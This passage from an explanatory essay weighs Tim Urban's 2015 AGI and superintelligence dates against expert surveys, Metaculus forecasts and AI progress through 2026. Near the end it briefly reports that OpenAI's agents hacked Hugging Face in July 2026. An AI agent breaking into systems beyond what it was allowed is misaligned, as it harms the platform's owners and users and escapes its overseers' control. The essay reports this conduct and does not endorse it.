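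He also overstated the experts' confidence. Their median year for a 90 percent chance of AGI was 2075, so he told teenage readers that over half the group was almost certain it would arrive in their lifetime. But 28 respondents said they would never be 90 percent sure, and the survey's averages omit them. If the medians omit them too, only about 42 percent of all respondents gave 2075 or earlier.

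Barrat's survey was looser. Mills (2018), in *AGI-11 survey*, described what appears to be the same one, which Barrat ran with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They emailed people after a 2011 conference, and 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied. Each respondent used their own definition of AGI. Urban found the results "pretty similar" to those of the larger survey, but this is weak confirmation because both surveys relied on the same series of AGI conferences.

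### Where 2060 came from

Urban inferred the 2060 estimate for superintelligence himself. Respondents to the larger survey estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30 years, of reaching the human level. Their median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Respondents were not asked when the likelihood would reach 50 percent, so Urban guessed that the median expert would have said 20 years, and added this to 2040.

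The guess was reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers reaches 50 percent at about 19 years. Urban warned that all these statistics were speculative, but then claimed that a large portion of the experts would find 2060 "a very reasonable estimate". The most-cited authors probably would have disagreed. They gave superintelligence only a 50 percent chance within thirty years of human-level AI, so applying Urban's method to their answers gives 2080.

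Respondents also estimated how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. Urban reported the average answers as 52 percent for a good or extremely good outcome, 31 percent for a bad or extremely bad one and 17 percent for a neutral one. He concluded that the experts were "pretty sure this will be a huge deal". In the full figures, respondents gave 24 percent to "extremely good" and 18 percent to "extremely bad", leaving 58 percent for milder outcomes. By contrast, Urban thought superintelligence would probably end in immortality or extinction. He noted, however, that the question was about AGI, and supposed that the neutral share would have been lower for superintelligence.

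### What Urban has said about the dates since 2022

A limited search found no interview, X post or blog post since 2022 in which Urban says whether these dates now look too early or too late. It also found nothing he wrote for the posts' tenth anniversary in January 2025. He may well have given an opinion in one of his many long spoken interviews.

If Urban has revisited these forecasts, he most likely did so on one of two podcasts. The first is This Week in Startups' *Tim Urban on the path to AGI and trends in tech history* (2023), from July of that year. An automatic summary of the conversation contains no forecast date for AGI. The second is American Optimist's *Tim Urban on Superintelligence, Mars, Fermi Paradox* (2025), released on 14 February, less than three weeks after the anniversary. Its host, the investor Joe Lonsdale, is a friend of Urban's. The chapter list includes "How Tim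 predicted the AI revolution" and "Should we pause AI research?", but the show notes don't include what Urban said on either topic.

The claim that Urban predicted the AI revolution is therefore the show's judgment, and it doesn't show what he thinks of his own record. The claim is fair in the sense that he told a large audience to take AI seriously years before most people did, but he didn't forecast when AGI would come. The dates he reported were other people's forecasts, and most of them are still in the future.

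The year 2060 came up again in Urban's October 2022 conversation with Peter Diamandis. It matches Urban's 2015 estimate for superintelligence, but he was not talking about AI in particular, and 2060 is a convenient round number.

### Scoring 2022 and 2040

The year 2022 ended without AGI, a month after ChatGPT came out. This does not refute the median expert's 10 percent forecast, because something with a 10 percent chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. A sceptic who was certain in 2013 that AGI would not arrive by 2022 would have given this outcome a probability of 100 percent, and the median expert gave it 90 percent, so the result favours the sceptic by only ten to nine. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

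The missed date has a small effect on the later ones. If the three medians were one expert's forecast, and she had learned nothing by the end of 2022 except that AGI had not arrived, she would have to spread the 10 percent she had put on an early arrival over the remaining possibilities. Her chance of AGI by 2040 would fall from 50 to 44 percent, and her 50 percent date would move to about 2044. In reality, she would also have learned what language models could do, which could easily outweigh this effect.

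It is too early to score the 2040 forecast. The median expert thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. Even an arrival in 2028 would not strongly contradict the survey, since a straight line between its first two dates gives a chance of about 23 percent by that year. Kurzweil's forecast will be easier to score. Urban reported it without odds, so it will be wrong if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029.

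### How expert forecasts have moved

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered a much larger survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey of 738 researchers the year before. The 2040 forecast Urban reported was for machines doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than beating people at every task, so the later date doesn't show that experts had become more cautious. Answers to these surveys also vary greatly with the wording. When the question was when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50 percent year was 2116.

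Forecasts of AGI then swung back and forth. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on risks from AI, reported that at the start of 2025 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. About a year later, they expected it in November 2033. He attributed the delay mainly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training them on mathematics and code, he said, had not made them much better at messier jobs such as organising an event. More than two thirds of their improvement had come from giving them longer to think, and there were not enough chips in the world to keep increasing that time.

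The mood had already changed again by the time Wiblin published his review, and in July 2026 he called it possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever put out. AI agents had become good enough at programming for people to give them whole projects. They often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. The length of task they could complete had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. An OpenAI model had also disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code.

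Even so, some careful forecasters gave dates close to the one in Urban's post. In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038. By this he meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He thought it was less likely to arrive within nine months, but he could not rule that out.

| When | Who | What they forecast | Central date |
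|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 respondents | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Better than humans at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Better than humans at every task | 2047 |
| Start of 2025 | Metaculus users | Strong AGI | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | Metaculus users | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
| August 2026 | Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |

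Only the rows with the same wording are directly comparable. In those rows, researchers moved their date earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Metaculus users moved theirs later during 2025. Compared with these later forecasts, the median date Urban reported was neither far too early nor obviously too late.

Wiblin gave a reason to expect AGI either fairly soon or after a longer wait. AI companies have grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. At current rates there will be little left to take by about 2032, and progress would then depend more on building new chip factories. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress may slow in the years up to 2040.

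### A sudden jump or an uneven climb

The forecast dates could turn out right even if the sudden intelligence explosion Urban described in 2015 never happens. AI has progressed fast since then, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described it as getting a bit more useful every month, "gradually but relentlessly".

It has also been very uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* called the systems' skills "spiky", because a model can be far better than any expert in some respects and idiotic in others. Wiblin found the same pattern in July 2026, when models that could do a day's programming still struggled to manage a real café and a real shop. This is partly because a computer can automatically check whether a program works, so developers can let a model try many times and reinforce whatever succeeded. Running a shop gives much less of this feedback.

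Unlike the machine in Urban's 90-minute scenario, language models were never at a four-year-old's level in every ability. They could write essays before they could reliably do a simple errand, so people learn little about what they can do by placing them on a single staircase of intelligence.

Urban did better on the method, because language models are artificial neural networks, which were his example of copying the brain. Muehlhauser had thought neural networks were probably a poor example of the insights AGI would need. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 40 percent of respondents picked neural networks as one of the approaches that would contribute most, behind cognitive science at 48 percent. Urban deserves only modest credit, because neural networks were one item in a list of possible routes.

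None of this disproves the sudden jump, which he expected to start once AI reached roughly the human level and could improve itself. AI already writes most of the code at one leading company, so self-improvement is closer than it was in 2015. But Wiblin cautioned that coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the staff do. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, at first left this effect out of its model. Including it moved the forecast dates back by one to two years.

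Urban's three levels also left a gap between narrow AI and AGI. He expected narrow AI to cause only isolated disasters, and he expected deliberate, independent action only from machines at or above the human level. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were much more general than a chess program but short of AGI as Urban defined it.

If AI stays this uneven, people may still disagree in 2040 about whether the forecast for that year came true. By then, a machine might do nearly all office work but be very bad at plumbing, nursing and cooking. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should have explained whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.
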